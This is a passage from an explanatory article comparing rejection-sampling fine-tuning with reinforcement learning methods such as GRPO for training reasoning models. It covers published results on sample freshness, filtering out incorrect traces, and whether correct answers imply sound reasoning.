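RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on both models, and ordinary RAFT came within four. On the Qwen model, RAFT beat repeated rounds of DPO, which reached 48.8%. Xiong and colleagues tuned every method, so GRPO didn't have the disadvantage it had in Chaudhry's experiment.

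Xiong and colleagues measured sampled accuracy. Chaudhry's fine-tuning came closer to GRPO on that measure than on greedy accuracy, but not nearly as close as RAFT did. The next table gives the share of GRPO's improvement in sampled accuracy that each version of rejection sampling achieved.

| Method | New samples | Share of GRPO's improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Chaudhry, one round | Once | 26% to 40% |
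| Chaudhry, three rounds | Three times | 47% |
| Xiong and colleagues, RAFT | Every iteration | 84% to 88% |
| Xiong and colleagues, RAFT++ | Every iteration | 95% to 99% |

This pattern is consistent with fresh samples mattering a great deal, but the experiments also differed in other ways. Xiong and colleagues used so much more data that Chaudhry's entire budget of 19,200 answers would have covered fewer than five of their iterations. They also had thousands of times as many problems, so RAFT didn't have to train repeatedly on the same hundred. Fresh samples also help with the imbalance between easy and hard problems, because a hard problem contributes more correct answers as the policy improves.

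Even with constantly refreshed training data, learning only from successes limited later progress. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but slowed after about 100 iterations, and GRPO overtook it. By then, the RAFT++ policy's answers had become much less varied, which left it fewer chances to discover new solutions. Relaxing the clipping so that a token's probability could rise further in one update kept the answers more varied and improved the later results. So RAFT++ may be as good a choice as GRPO for a short training run, but learning from failures becomes more useful in a longer one.

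Xiong and colleagues also found that training on some failures does harm. When every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, Reinforce makes them all less probable without any example of a better one. Dropping these problems improved Reinforce more than any other change, whereas dividing rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, made little difference. GRPO already ignores such problems, and so does rejection-sampling fine-tuning, because there are no correct answers to keep. This may be why curating the problems didn't help fine-tuning in Chaudhry's experiment.

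GRPO also did better than both RAFT and DPO on every test set in *Aletheia* (2026), which trained language models to judge programs. RAFT and DPO were close to each other. RAFT's near-tie with GRPO in math therefore may not carry over to other tasks.

### Using both methods

A developer can use both rejection sampling and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that the policy sometimes produces. *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code* reports that reinforcement learning failed to master LiveCodeBench even in a test that trained directly on its problems. Fine-tuning first on reasoning written by another model, QwQ, helped a great deal.

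Ettinger and colleagues report that the final reinforcement learning stage raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model's score on IFEval from 75.9 to 88.2 and on a set of logic puzzles from 60.6 to 66.5. On the AIME math competition, the model gained two points on the 2025 problems but lost three on the 2024 problems. Before this stage, the developers removed coding problems that the model solved in at least six of eight attempts, the same threshold Chaudhry used for easy problems. During training, they also replaced any group of answers that all received the same reward.

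Rejection sampling can also follow reinforcement learning, as in DeepSeek-R1. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that reasons before recommending items, used GRPO to train a separate specialist for each domain. The developers then sampled reasoning from the specialists and fine-tuned a single model on the selected examples. They argue that this preserves useful but rare answers that GRPO tends to lose as it concentrates on a few high-confidence ones. Here rejection sampling combines what several models have learned, and a comparison on a single task doesn't measure that.

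### Does removing wrong answers always help?

Keeping only the correct answers can help very little when a developer trains a model on reasoning written by another model. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 1,000 experiments on how to build such datasets. In one, the researchers generated 63,200 reasoning traces, applied different filters, and trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on 31,600 of the traces that remained. The table includes this experiment and three others.

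| Model and test | Only answers that passed | No correctness filter |
|---|---|---|
| 7B model, math | 61.4 | 64.8 |
| 7B model, LiveCodeBench | 36.0 | 38.5 |
| Earlier 7B model, average of math, code and science | 41.9 | 45.0 |
| Earlier 32B model, average of math, code and science | 64.5 | 62.1 |

Filtering lowered the score in every comparison that used a 7-billion-parameter model, but it helped the 32-billion-parameter model. The checks were imperfect, so some of the harm may have come from rejecting correct answers. A GPT model checked the math answers in the first row, and another language model wrote the tests for the second. Guha and colleagues skipped the filtering step for their final dataset because no filter clearly beat training on everything.

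Ai2 found something similar. According to *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code*, removing programs that failed their tests often made reasoning models worse, though the post gives no figures. Removing them did not hurt when the training data contained only answers without reasoning. For the released Olmo 3 data, Ettinger and colleagues nevertheless ran tests on generated programs and checked whether responses followed precise instructions, but about 750,000 of the 2.3 million examples were OpenThoughts math traces that nobody had filtered for correctness.

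Part of the explanation is that filtering mostly removes answers to hard problems, which creates the same imbalance that weakened fine-tuning on the counting task. *OpenCodeReasoning* (2025) shows how strong this effect can be. It used tests to sort solutions to competition problems, then trained Qwen2.5 14B Instruct on either correct solutions or an equal number of incorrect ones. The model scored 47.0 on LiveCodeBench after training on the correct solutions and 52.3 after training on the incorrect ones, which came from harder problems. Training on all 445,618 solutions gave 54.1, though that dataset was about three times as large.

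In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with more recent models. They had Qwen3 4B write 16 answers to each of 3,000 math problems, which gave 22,222 correct and 25,778 incorrect traces. Models trained only on the incorrect traces improved 94.7% as much as models trained on the correct ones. On tests of science, coding and general reasoning, the two groups usually scored within about a point of each other.

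After training on incorrect traces, Qwen3 4B Base solved 34.6% of the problems those traces had got wrong, up from 13.1% before training, so it hadn't simply memorized the wrong answers. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models mainly learned how to reason in organized steps, which a trace can demonstrate even if it contains an arithmetic mistake. Adding five incorrect traces for each of 512 correct ones raised a smaller model's average math score from 20.4% to 26.4%, but the benefit shrank as the number of correct traces grew.

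They also found that 500 problems with many traces each worked about as well as 16,000 problems with a few each. This makes it less likely that Chaudhry's fine-tuning failed only because it had too few problems, although its 100 problems are well below 500, and those traces came from a different model.

That difference in source limits what these findings imply for best-of-n rejection sampling. A base model can learn a new way of reasoning from another model's mistakes. When it trains on its own answers, it already reasons that way, so the verifier's marks are the only new information. In Chaudhry's experiment, replacing those marks with random rewards lowered greedy accuracy from 67.3% to 47.7%. This was a single reinforcement learning run, but it suggests that developers have more reason to filter answers sampled from the model they are training than answers copied from a stronger model.

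Filtering can also help with longer tasks. In *SWE-Dev* (2025), which trained agents to fix software, using 1,000 selected attempts gave a success rate of 16.2%, higher than using a larger unfiltered dataset. With 2,000 selected attempts, the rate was 18.0%. An offline reinforcement learning method, which learned from a fixed set of attempts, including failures, reached 17.0% with 1,800. Learning from failures evidently doesn't guarantee an advantage if the samples aren't refreshed.

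A correct final answer doesn't mean the reasoning is sound. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) examined a medical model before and after training on another model's reasoning. On 784 questions that both versions answered correctly, 22.1% of reasoning steps were judged wrong before training and 37.5% after, excluding uncertain steps. A verifier that checks only the answer would accept all of those responses.

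Some methods train the model on wrong attempts without presenting them as correct. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) builds training examples that combine incorrect reasoning with a corrected solution. It includes more wrong attempts for problems that the model often gets wrong in different ways, and prioritizes the most common wrong answers. This keeps more information about hard problems, but still requires at least one correct solution to each.
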